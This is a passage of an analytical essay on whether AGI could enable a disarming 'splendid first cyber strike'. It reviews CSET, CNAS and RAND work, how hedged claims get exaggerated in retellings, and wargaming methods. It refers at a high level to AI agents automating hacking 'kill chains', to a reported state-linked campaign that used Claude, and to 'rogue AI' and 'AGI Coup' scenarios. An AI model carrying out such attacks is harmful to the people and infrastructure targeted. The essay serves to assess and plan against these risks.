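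Retaliating in cyberspace means attacking, so anything that makes attacks easier for everyone also makes retaliation easier. A would also have better tools, and might manage 199. But a general shift towards offence brings A closer to a disarming strike only if it helps A find and disable B's hackers more than it helps the surviving hackers hit back.

CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of modelling, contains a more realistic case. If AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30 per cent more computers would be exposed after a hundred days than without it. Attackers would benefit because most of the delay in defence comes from installing patches, not writing them, and an instant exploit works against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. If owners installed patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about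 a quarter. The summary gives the fall in exposed computers after a hundred days as "400 percent", which is impossible and probably means a factor of four or five. The extra exposed computers would help criminals and spies everywhere, and the result does not depend on one state having the tools before another.

### Running costs, speed and failure

Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it can watch large networks and react immediately. He also describes three developments that could reverse this. He gives these more space than the benefits to defenders, explaining that a reversal would be destabilising and that the evidence for it is not necessarily stronger.

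The rising cost of running the best AI could favour attackers. An ordinary antivirus program costs almost nothing to run on another thousand computers, which suits defenders because they have so many to protect. The most capable AI models, however, cost money every time they run, and they often do better the longer they run. If a thorough search of one system costs $10,000, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $50 million to search them all, while an attacker could search the twenty most promising for $200,000. The attacker might find flaws that the company could not afford to look for.

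Withers reports that the price of a given level of capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a year later the company could run the same search for $5 million. But by then attackers might have a better model for the original price. Withers also thinks complex software contains so many flaws that better tools will keep finding more.

This argument holds for attackers who can choose their targets. A state that wants to disarm a rival has to search every system the rival might retaliate with, so it faces the kind of cost that Withers expects defenders to struggle to pay. The rival can spend its money on protecting its hacking tools and leave systems it doesn't need for retaliation, such as the tax office's, less protected.

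Withers considers the second development, full automation of the "kill chain" (the steps from first reconnaissance to final effect), perhaps the most destabilising. Cyberattacks now take months to prepare, which limits how generals can use them. If an army decides in March to cross a river in April, and wants to stop the railway on the far side that night, its hackers probably need to be inside the railway's computers already. Somebody must have guessed long before that this railway would matter, and many such guesses turn out to be wrong. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI could do all the work in a few days, a general could order a cyberattack when the need arose. Withers therefore expects automation to make cyberattacks far more effective, "for example, in supporting invasions".

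He adds that this could be destabilising if it makes military first strikes more viable. This is the closest he comes to RAND's example, but he has in mind a conventional attack with help from hackers, which could succeed even if the victim kept all its own hackers. In Mitre's example the victim cannot "hack back", but he also worries about victims who can, because two automated forces might then escalate faster than diplomats could calm things down.

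Automation could also help attackers inside isolated networks. Hackers often steer an intrusion from outside, and defenders can detect the traffic. After Russian hackers entered many American organisations through SolarWinds software, defenders identified and redirected the intruders' communications, which helped them see how far the breach extended. Stuxnet's makers largely avoided this problem by programming the attack in advance, but this required years of intelligence on the Iranian plant. An AI agent might work out the steps for itself once inside.

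Lohn points out that the agent has to run on the victim's computers, where a large model would be conspicuous, or send data to a larger model outside, which creates the telltale traffic again. The defender can run the best model it can afford. The defender loses this advantage when attackers look for flaws in publicly available code, because they can do that on their own machines.

Withers wrote in September 2025 that a fully autonomous hacker was still speculative. He relied on an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, about half as fast as METR now reports. Given the faster pace and the autonomous attacks Booz Allen describes, his argument about automation deserves more weight now than when he made it.

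His third concern is that AI makes mistakes, which harm defenders more than attackers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights. A defender who lets AI install patches automatically risks crashing its own computers in the same way, whereas an attacker whose AI fails can often try again. Attackers might also turn a defender's tools against it, for example by tricking an AI that isolates suspicious machines into isolating healthy ones, which Withers compares to an autoimmune disease.

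An attacker trying to disarm a state would have only one chance, so failure would matter more than in an ordinary attack. Lohn notes that even a failed ordinary attack can reveal the attacker's intentions and tools.

Withers mentions first strikes once more, when he discusses work by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider. States often become more vulnerable while reorganising around a new technology. A weaker rival might strike during that period, or the stronger state might strike first because it knows it is temporarily exposed. In either case, the attacker need not believe that it can prevent retaliation.

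### A larger claim from the same institute

Bill Drexel makes far bolder claims than Withers in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He writes that AI promises to change warfare "even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons" and urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority over China".

Drexel's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is about breadth. He argues that states use nuclear weapons almost entirely for deterrence, whereas AI can improve everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. This is close to what Mitre calls a shift in power through adoption, and it does not require any single weapon to be decisive. Drexel's case for superiority also rests largely on norms. He expects little cooperation from China and fears that if the two countries were nearly equal, they would race to the bottom on issues like automated killing and genetic engineering.

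Some of his points weigh against hopes of a lasting military lead. He notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived. He expects AI progress to be rapid by historical standards but still incremental, unfolding "over years rather than months". He also says that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. His summary lists cybersecurity among the catastrophic risks, and his example there is NotPetya, the code that wiped Maersk's servers in 2017 and also spread back to Russia.

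### Eighteen arguments and four levels of AI

Lohn did not set out to defend a position. He searched the literature and collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. He added 48 statements about the character of cyber conflict, which Jervis had compiled with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog. For each of these, Lohn asked how AI might strengthen or weaken it at four levels of progress:

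- **Status quo.** AI helps people work faster, but makes too many errors to act alone.
- **Reliable and independent.** AI can do routine work without supervision, such as applying security standards across a network.
- **Expert.** AI matches the best people at rare and creative tasks, such as discovering new kinds of flaw.
- **Hard limits.** AI surpasses every human but remains subject to mathematics and physics. It cannot copy data out of a network faster than the connection allows, for instance.

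He left out a fifth level, at which AI breaks limits that we consider absolute, because it is hard to reason about an intelligence without limits. Fearon makes much the same complaint about Calvinball.

Lohn suggests that the balance between offence and defence could swing back and forth as AI improves, rather than move steadily in one direction. Reliable AI might do the dull maintenance that defenders neglect, so that routine attacks fail. Expert AI might then find new flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Superhuman AI might help build systems that even superhuman attackers struggle to enter. He offers this only as a possible progression. If it is right, whether AI favours attackers depends on how good the AI is.

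Lohn identifies 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict and writes that there is "no single answer" to who benefits. He does not add up the effects because his method treats major and trivial advantages alike. In his shorter brief, which is slightly less neutral, he expects AI to harden networks as long as defenders can keep up with newly discovered flaws, but thinks attackers will gain some strategic advantages, including the ability to prepare attacks on more convenient timelines.

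Four of the nine arguments for offence on Lohn's list are that attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. A state trying to disarm its rival would keep only the choice of when, because the rival's means of retaliation determine its targets, its purpose and how many successes it needs.

### Whether weaker AI finds different flaws

Lohn describes a strong AI defending against a weaker one. The defender identifies and blocks a million methods of attack, while the attacker thinks of only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the defender has blocked 99.9 per cent of the methods that the attacker might think of. The chance that it has blocked all thousand is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. But if the stronger AI always finds everything that the weaker one finds, the attacker has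 no way in.

Withers also asks whether the United States can safely share its AI security tools. He notes that weaker human researchers sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, and recommends testing whether this is also true of AI. Evaluators could give strong and weak models the same programs and compare the flaws each finds.

Neither author applies this question to a disarming strike, where the answer would matter a great deal. Suppose A's AI is much better than B's. If A's AI finds every flaw that B's could, A can repair its own networks before it attacks, and B's surviving hackers will have only the implants they have already placed. If B's AI finds different flaws, B may be able to break into A's networks even after losing most of its cyber force. Real attacks often need several flaws in a row, so B's chances would be lower than in Lohn's simple contest, but a large lead in AI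 would still not by itself protect A from retaliation.

### First-strike weapons and fleeting leads

One of the 48 statements that Lohn examines is that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. Unlike in nuclear strategy, the phrase here means weapons that attackers have reason to use at the start of a conflict, because a defender who receives a warning can often defeat a cyberattack quickly. The Viasat hack was a first strike in this sense, since it came as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, but it did not stop Ukraine from hacking back.

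Lohn thinks AI could weaken this tendency. An attacker who expected to get into a network at short notice would have less reason to plant code in advance, or to hurry to use it before someone removed it. He expects states to go on using cyberattacks mainly for low-stakes actions short of war.

Another statement is that superiority in cyberspace does not last. Lohn expects AI to make it even shorter-lived, because the country with the best model may be only a few innovations from losing its lead, and because AI gives expertise to countries that had little. He also expects AI to help hackers replace lost tools quickly. If it does, a victim's hackers could be back at work fairly soon, although they may still need time to set up new servers and convincing false identities.

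He does leave one way for a government to stay ahead, because governments have classified data and hacking tools that AI companies lack. If an AI needed these to attack very well, a government could keep a lead in hacking without having the best general-purpose AI. An AI that relied on secret data and tools would suit Mitre's example better than a model anyone can buy, and outsiders would find it very hard to measure.

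### Layers and proofs

In May 2025 Lohn thought layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers, but by December he was more worried. According to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he argued in *The National Interest* that AI-assisted hacking was a sign that defence in depth, which puts several barriers between an attacker and its target, was breaking down. The month before, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate most of a spying campaign.

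Adaptable attackers are a problem for layered defences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network has four barriers, and each stops nine attempts out of ten. An attacker who has to start again after every failure will get through about once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can hold its position after each success and keep trying the next barrier needs about ten attempts per barrier, or forty in all. The barriers still help, because every failure gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack, but they protect much less than the first figure suggests.

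Attackers cannot wear down a mathematical proof in this way. In formal verification, somebody writes a proof that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it should not, and a computer checks each step. Withers and Lohn both recommended in 2025 that the US government fund more of it. Few programs had such proofs because they took so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

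Withers suggests that AI could do some of this work, which would extend proofs to far more systems. People would still have to state precisely what each program must never do, which he considers very hard. Lohn adds that commonly used encryption has no such proof either, and experts only believe that it is difficult to break.

A proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. A program that never misreads its memory will still let in an intruder with a stolen password. Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works. Lohn still sees a large benefit, because defenders can concentrate on protecting those assumptions.

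Some of Mitre's colleagues at RAND have also reportedly found that AI favours the cyber defender. Their study covers four competitions in future warfare: the three that Mitre described, and cyber offence against cyber defence. This finding would not rule out a splendid first cyber strike, but people who think one is possible would have to explain why one state could be an exception to the general trend.

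Better cyber defence could help a state disarm its rival if the rival lacked the same defence. State B can hack back only through flaws in state A's networks. If A alone could prove its important software secure, it would remove much of B's ability to retaliate in cyberspace without attacking anything, just as a missile shield would block nuclear retaliation. But society relies heavily on open-source code, as Withers points out, and any repairs A published there would protect B as well.

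## How the reports hedge, and how the hedges get lost

Mitre told the Senate only that AGI "might" make a splendid first cyber strike possible, so RAND researchers can find that AI favours cyber defenders without contradicting him. Some people who later repeated the idea used stronger words. One list of weapons that advanced AI "will enable" now includes such a strike and cites RAND in its footnotes.

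### Four strengths of claim

People who write about the future use "possible", "credible", "plausible" and "probable" loosely. To compare RAND's sentences, we can give each word a fixed meaning, from weakest to strongest.

1. An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. A coin could land heads twenty times in a row, though the chance is about one in a million.
2. It is technically credible if someone who knows the field can describe how to bring it about with existing methods or modest extensions of them. Engineers could probably dig a railway tunnel under the Bering Strait, though perhaps nobody will ever pay for one.
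3. It is plausible if the evidence, about people's motives as well as the technology, gives a sensible person reason to think it may really happen.
4. It is probable if it is more likely to happen than not.

In the summary of their February 2025 paper, Mitre and Predd call the emergence of AGI "plausible", and Mitre repeated the word to the senators. In a later essay, Mitre and Predd "accept" AI that matches or exceeds people as "a technically credible possibility". That phrase is weaker on this scale, though they probably did not intend to weaken their claim. "Accept" also suggests a working assumption more than a finding.

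Mitre writes that AGI "might enable" a wonder weapon, so he claims only that it is possible. He then writes that the resulting advantage "could" upset the military balance, a second possibility that depends on the first. His written testimony never uses the words "likely" or "probable".

He seems to have chosen "might" deliberately, because he drops it where he has more evidence. When he discusses nonexperts who want dangerous weapons, he writes without a hedge that developments in related fields "are lowering execution barriers". But he also introduces the whole list without one ("AGI presents five hard national security problems") and hedges only in the individual items.

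The cyber strike can happen only if AGI emerges and also makes the strike possible. If a senator takes "plausible" to mean a 50 per cent chance and "might" to mean 10 per cent, the chance of a strike capability is 5 per cent. A colleague who takes "might" to mean 1 per cent gets 0.5 per cent, and one who takes it to mean 40 per cent gets 20 per cent, though all three have understood the testimony correctly.

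### What each hedge protects

"Might" is the only word in Mitre's sentence that bears on whether the weapon will exist. The other hedges do different jobs.

The words "for example" make the cyber strike one kind of wonder weapon, so it cannot be more likely than wonder weapons in general. An argument for taking wonder weapons seriously is therefore a weaker argument for the cyber strike. Readers tend to judge the example more likely, because a detailed story is easier to believe than a general category. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though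 its scenario included the suspension the first group was asked about.

The second "might", in "what might be called", hedges the name, which Mitre borrows from nuclear strategy, and has no bearing on likelihood. Nothing after it is hedged, and the strike "completely disables" the retaliation. That is natural in a hypothetical, since Mitre defines the imagined capability by its result. But if someone quotes the example without the opening "might", it reads like a description of a weapon that works.

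Mitre calls the pace of AGI "uncertain and hotly debated," but he is referring only to when AGI might arrive. He says nothing similar about how long its owner would need to turn it into a weapon.

In its paper on US-China competition, CNAS declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge. It "stipulates" a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and calls what follows "informed speculation". This is unusually clear, and nobody can refute a stipulation. But the paper's later claims hold only in the stipulated world, and people who quote them seldom mention that. The risk of exaggeration is small in this case, because the paper aims to add realism to a debate that "often veers into the fantastical".

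### Words with numbers attached

American intelligence agencies have struggled with vague words for decades. In 1951 they warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote such estimates, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A survey in the 1960s of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers found broad agreement on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but none on "possible" or on many verb forms.

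The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons did far more damage. The classified version often used phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". Officials cut many of these from the public version, which made judgements read as facts. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainty.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the present rule in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts expressing likelihood must choose from seven pairs of terms, each with a percentage band. "Likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80 per cent, "unlikely" means 20 to 45, and "remote" means 1 to 5. "Might", "could" and "possible" have no band, and neither does "plausible", which the directive uses only for alternative explanations analysts should consider. The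 lowest band starts at 1 per cent, so the directive has no term for a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is where some critics might put a splendid cyber strike.

The directive does not apply to RAND or to a witness before Congress. Under it, analysts are supposed to discuss an unlikely event as an alternative if it could have large effects, covering matters such as its likelihood, its implications or the assumptions behind it. Mitre's sentence could go in that part of an intelligence report, but it could not be the main judgement without a likelihood band. Analysts are also supposed to name, where appropriate, indicators that would change their assessment if observed. Mitre names none for the wonder weapon.

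*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts numbers on the theory that a rival would sabotage any country racing alone towards superintelligence. Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60 per cent chance of sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent, which ODNI would call "unlikely". The figures are personal guesses, but a reader who thinks the second should be 20 per cent can recalculate the result. Delaney gives no figure for wonder weapons.

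### What could count against a "might"

The claim that AGI might make a splendid cyber strike possible would be hard to refute even if it were false. Mitre sets no date, so the passage of time can't prove him wrong. Fearon argues that a disarming nuclear strike is unlikely, but even if we extend his argument to cyber forces, an unlikely strike might still be possible. Only a proof of impossibility would refute the claim, and the nearest thing to one, Geist's work on computational complexity, concerns finding hidden forces on a battlefield and has little bearing on hacking.

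Experiments could still help estimate the chance that a disarming cyber strike would succeed. A government could hide a hundred implants in a copy of a power company's network and count how many its best AI finds. It could also measure how quickly hackers get back to work after an exercise wipes their computers, or how many months rivals take to match a new model. Poor results for the attacker would lower the estimate, and good results would raise it. But Mitre attaches no probability to his claim, so even a test that halved the estimate would not make his sentence any less true.

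Other warnings about AI and hacking are easier to check. Axios reported that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water, and that they expect it within 6 to 12 months. In *The Day After 2* (2026), Sean Lawson, a scholar of cybersecurity rhetoric, says he thinks this repeats a script that has failed for thirty years. By October 2027, it will be clear whether the forecast has come true.

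A planner would reply that even a small chance of losing a war deserves a plan, and Mitre and Predd defend their study of AGI this way. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), a Foreign Affairs article, begins with events that wrecked presidents' plans, among them the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is a good reason to have some plan, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on it, since many disasters are possible and a 5 per cent chance deserves more money than a 0.05 per cent chance. "Assume the worst" is advice to planners, but someone who sees only the headline could easily read it as a prediction.

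### One sentence and its retellings

Several writers have repeated Mitre's example since March 2025. The wording has changed most in how sure they are that the weapon will exist and in what they say the strike would disable.

| Where the claim appears | The weapon | What the strike would disable |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre's written testimony, March 2025 | AGI "might enable" it | "a retaliatory cyberstrike" |
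| Mitre's video on RAND's website, March 2025 | AGI "might enable" it | Not stated |
| The Washington Times, opening sentence, March 2025 | Lawmakers "need to prepare for the sudden emergence" of it | Not stated |
| Amadori and colleagues, September 2025 | AI "will enable" it | "retaliatory capabilities" |
| Delaney, on superintelligence | A state with a large lead "can also develop" it | No cyber strike mentioned |
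| Philip Root's game model for RAND, abstract, June 2026 | "The advent of" it | No cyber strike mentioned |

RAND itself was the first to shorten the claim. The written testimony directs readers to a RAND web page with the transcript of a video in which Mitre gives a shorter version. He keeps "might", "for example" and "what might be called", but stops at "splendid first cyber strike" and leaves out the clause about cyber retaliation. He also leaves out the passage that calls AGI plausible and its pace uncertain, so viewers hear about a million programmers and five problems without being told that AGI may not arrive. These look like cuts for length, and one change makes the claim milder, since the implications of the million programmers are "profound" in writing but only "substantial" on video. But without the clause about retaliation, nothing in the sentence shows people who know Kahn's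 term that Mitre did not mean nuclear missiles.

A day after the hearing, The Washington Times opened its story by reporting that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of wonder weapons "in cyberspace". Mitre had asked the government to plan for AGI, which he called plausible. The newspaper applied his request to wonder weapons, which he had called only possible, and treated his cyber example as the whole category. It also presented his opinion as a warning from RAND, although his first footnote says that he was not speaking for RAND.

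The rest of the story is more careful. The second paragraph says such weaponry "could emerge", and the article then quotes the original sentence in full, including the limit to cyber retaliation. A reader who finishes it therefore learns more about what Mitre meant than someone who watches RAND's video. Most of the distortion is in the opening sentence, which people are also most likely to read and repeat.

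Lawson blames the press for treating a scenario "itself as evidence of threat", reasoning that if serious people are worried, there must be something to worry about. This criticism fits the newspaper's opening better than it fits Mitre, who never suggests that catastrophe is inevitable, as it is in the script Lawson describes. The article's only evidence for the weapon is that a RAND vice president described it to a Senate committee.

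Summaries do not always strip out hedges. The summary of Mitre's June 2025 talk includes the lines that a wonder weapon "could take many forms" and that "no such tools currently exist", which the testimony does not plainly state. It mentions "advanced cyber capabilities" but omits the splendid strike.

In August 2025 the RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino turned the five problems into a framework, asking how each might push the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. This exercise requires the reader to suppose that each problem exists, so Mitre's "might" becomes an "if". Chase and Marcellino use the word "likely" about policy, when they say that some cooperation is likely to leave both countries better able to avoid outcomes that neither wants. A researcher can reasonably be more confident about how to respond to a wonder weapon than about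 whether one will ever exist. The risk is that "wonder weapons" becomes a familiar heading, which later writers cite without going back to the hedged sentence that introduced it.

Amadori and colleagues' wording changes the claim most. Their "will enable" reports what believers in AI dominance expect, and they call the cyber weapons only "potentially capable" of disabling retaliation. But where RAND's example had "a retaliatory cyberstrike", they have "retaliatory capabilities", which include nuclear missiles. The same list includes defences that would undermine mutual assured destruction, so a reader would naturally think of nuclear forces and take a claim about hackers as one about the end of nuclear deterrence.

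Delaney's "can" is also stronger than "might", but he is writing about superintelligence, which surpasses people in every strategically important domain, while RAND's AGI might only equal them. He also assumes a large lead and warns that he does not endorse every argument he collects. A few paragraphs later he argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

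Root's abstract calls the emergence of AGI "possible" and then lists the "advent" of wonder weapons as part of his model. A modeller has to do something like this, because a weapon affects a game only if the players might have it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND essay, handle the claim most cautiously. They write that "expectations" of an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage are driving a race to AGI. This is a much bigger advantage than the "significant" one in Mitre's testimony, but they present it as something people believe, without endorsing it. Retellings can feed such beliefs. A Chinese official who read only the opening of the Washington Times story would learn that RAND, which does research for the US armed forces, was telling Congress to get ready for these weapons, but not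 that the witness had called them a possibility.

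## Forecast or planning contingency

Mitre asked the Senate to plan for AGI, but he was not predicting a cyber first strike. Writing about the future includes forecasts, planning contingencies and scenarios, and readers need a different test for each.

### Forecasts, contingencies and scenarios

A forecast states that something will happen, or will happen with a stated or implied probability. The most useful forecasts include a date and rules for deciding whether the event took place. RAND used to run a website for such forecasts. One question there, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), concerned critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The rules specified how AI had to contribute, who could attribute the attack to a state, and how much disruption was required (a two-hour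 outage was enough). The last combined estimate from the 67 participants was 4 per cent, and no such attack happened.

We can learn little about the forecasters' skill from this result. By the end of June there was hardly any time left for an attack, and someone who had said 20 per cent would also have correctly thought an attack unlikely. We would need hundreds of questions to check whether events that people rate at 4 per cent happen about 4 per cent of the time.

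A planning contingency is an event that planners prepare for because it would matter greatly, without claiming that it is likely. A school that holds a fire drill is not forecasting a fire, and the drill is not a mistake if no fire occurs that year. A contingency can still be a bad choice if the event is impossible, the damage would be small, or the preparation is useless or too expensive. A critic can argue any of these without waiting to see whether the event happens.

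A scenario is an account of how events might unfold, detailed enough for people to work out what they would do. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), from Convergence Analysis, describes scenario planning as a way to compare strategies when nobody can predict reliably, and as a complement to forecasting. But people can also use a scenario as a forecast. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, presents its scenario as a set of concrete predictions so that others can judge years later who was right.

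### A question that begins with "if"

Mitre treats the cyber strike as a contingency. After asking what the government would do if a company could produce a million programmers on demand, he added, "At RAND, we are planning for it," The Washington Times reported. His rubric of five problems is also meant for planning, since it tests whether a defence strategy would cope with each problem, regardless of how likely that problem is. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's AGI exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

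Planners still depend on forecasts, even unstated ones, because there would be little point in hurrying to prepare for an AI that was two centuries away. The summary of the collection by Kreps and colleagues begins, "As humanity approaches the technological capacity to develop" AGI, which implies that AGI is getting close. So RAND treats the cyber strike as a contingency but relies on an informal forecast about AGI to justify planning for it now.

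RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for that forecast. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, they found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power increasingly point to AGI in the 2030s. They also found that nobody has independently validated some of the most influential models, and that well-informed experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence. They recommend strategies that would work under many timelines, and that governments adjust their responses when they observe particular triggers.

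### Brundage's dated forecast

RAND does publish outright forecasts. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, contributed the boldest one to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone makes a significant effort to prevent it. He takes no position on robots. The date is clear and the event fairly clear, but he gives no probability, and people might later disagree about whether a slowdown in 2027 was the kind of effort he meant.

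Brundage forecast that by the end of 2025 AI would "likely be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and math." For coding, this was too early. On METR's trend, the best public models at that time could complete software tasks that take human experts roughly four hours, but only half the time.

He did better on cybersecurity, where he expected a "transformation" by the same date. Anthropic disclosed the largely automated Chinese spying campaign in November 2025, and by the following spring AI had made hacking much easier for novices. But "transformation" is vague, and a generous judge would have counted much smaller changes as one.

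Brundage's forecast for 2027 has a year left to run. It is about what AI will be able to do in offices, and it does not predict that any state will be able to carry out a disarming cyber strike. Rejecting his date therefore does not refute Mitre, who named no date. Even a reader who accepts the date would need a separate argument that AGI could find and disable all of a rival's hacking teams.

The collection's editors, who included Mitre and Predd, wrote that its papers do not offer "single, unified predictions". They also softened Brundage's forecast in their summary, changing "almost every" valuable computer task to "most".

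### Eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight possible worlds after AGI. They constructed these worlds by asking whether one actor or several would develop AGI, and who would gain power as a result. Pavel also helped write *AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 RAND essay on how AI in general could affect the rise and fall of nations.

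| Who gains | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose the futures with the largest effects rather than the most probable ones, and call them "perhaps unlikely but significant". They read the existing literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised the drafts. They assumed throughout that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so their scenarios are not evidence for either assumption. They acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, and that the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots.

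The whole set would be hard to mistake for a forecast, because the eight worlds contradict each other. The United States cannot both dominate the world and lose it to an authoritarian rival. However, a grid of eight equal boxes can make the worlds look equally likely, and nothing in the method supports that.

The team drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed in the early 1990s. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and choose "signposts", events that would show an assumption was failing. For example, American generals might assume that they could always answer a cyberattack with one of their own. That assumption would be in doubt if their hidden implants started disappearing from many Chinese networks in the same week. The generals could watch for such disappearances without agreeing on how likely they were.

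Pavel and colleagues defend their attention to unlikely events by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a 1962 introduction to a book about the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". It is a good warning, but most unfamiliar dangers are improbable, and it doesn't help us identify the exceptions.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

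In each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players work through a single scenario as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. As RAND describes it, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players assess what a crisis means for the country, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. Each scenario is also meant to be a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI.

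Each exercise lasts two hours. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 of them using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per exercise. RAND has since held many more. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 people responded to a simulated accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises using the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members.

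The method is older than the worry about AGI. Lawson traces its name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before turning to computers. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran an exercise six times between January and June 1995 for senior officials and people from telecommunications and computer companies, and described it in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996). In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia, and the players had to cope with attacks on information systems both at home and in the Gulf.

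The players in 1995 struggled to tell who was attacking, or whether anyone was. Thirty years later, a global cyberattack in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario raised the same problem. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times and found that participants wanted "mutually incompatible" responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They therefore recommended working on ways to identify an attacker quickly. This result would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

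In Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, the players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claims to have already reached it and asks the government for support. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. The players could not determine which side was right, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last.

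In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the closest to Mitre's example, China suddenly takes the lead in AI for hacking. RAND reportedly ran it six times, published the results in March 2026, and found that most participants favoured an aggressive response. That would be some evidence of how American officials might react if they believed China had such a lead, but not evidence that China is likely to get one, because the scenario assumes the lead.

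Six runs are few, even as evidence about reactions. People in the same room influence each other, so a dozen players in one session count for much less than a dozen separate opinions. If each group were as likely as not to act aggressively, four or more out of six would still do so about a third of the time. Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly and that the session will end after two hours.

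Researchers who study deterrence have few alternatives to wargames. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, because nothing happens. In a wargame, researchers can hear why players decided to hold back. They can also learn which facts officials would ask for and which legal powers they would lack. If ten groups in a row ask who is authorised to shut down a data centre, and nobody knows, the government has found a gap it can fix.

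Sometimes, though, a finding comes straight from the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), by Sytsma and three RAND colleagues, draws on 26 games about AI and the economy. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers very quickly, which was to be expected because they were playing through an economic crisis caused by AI.

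### A game for Congress

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the United States. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027, with a huge Chinese military exercise cutting off Taiwan while hackers prepared to attack the transport networks American forces would need.

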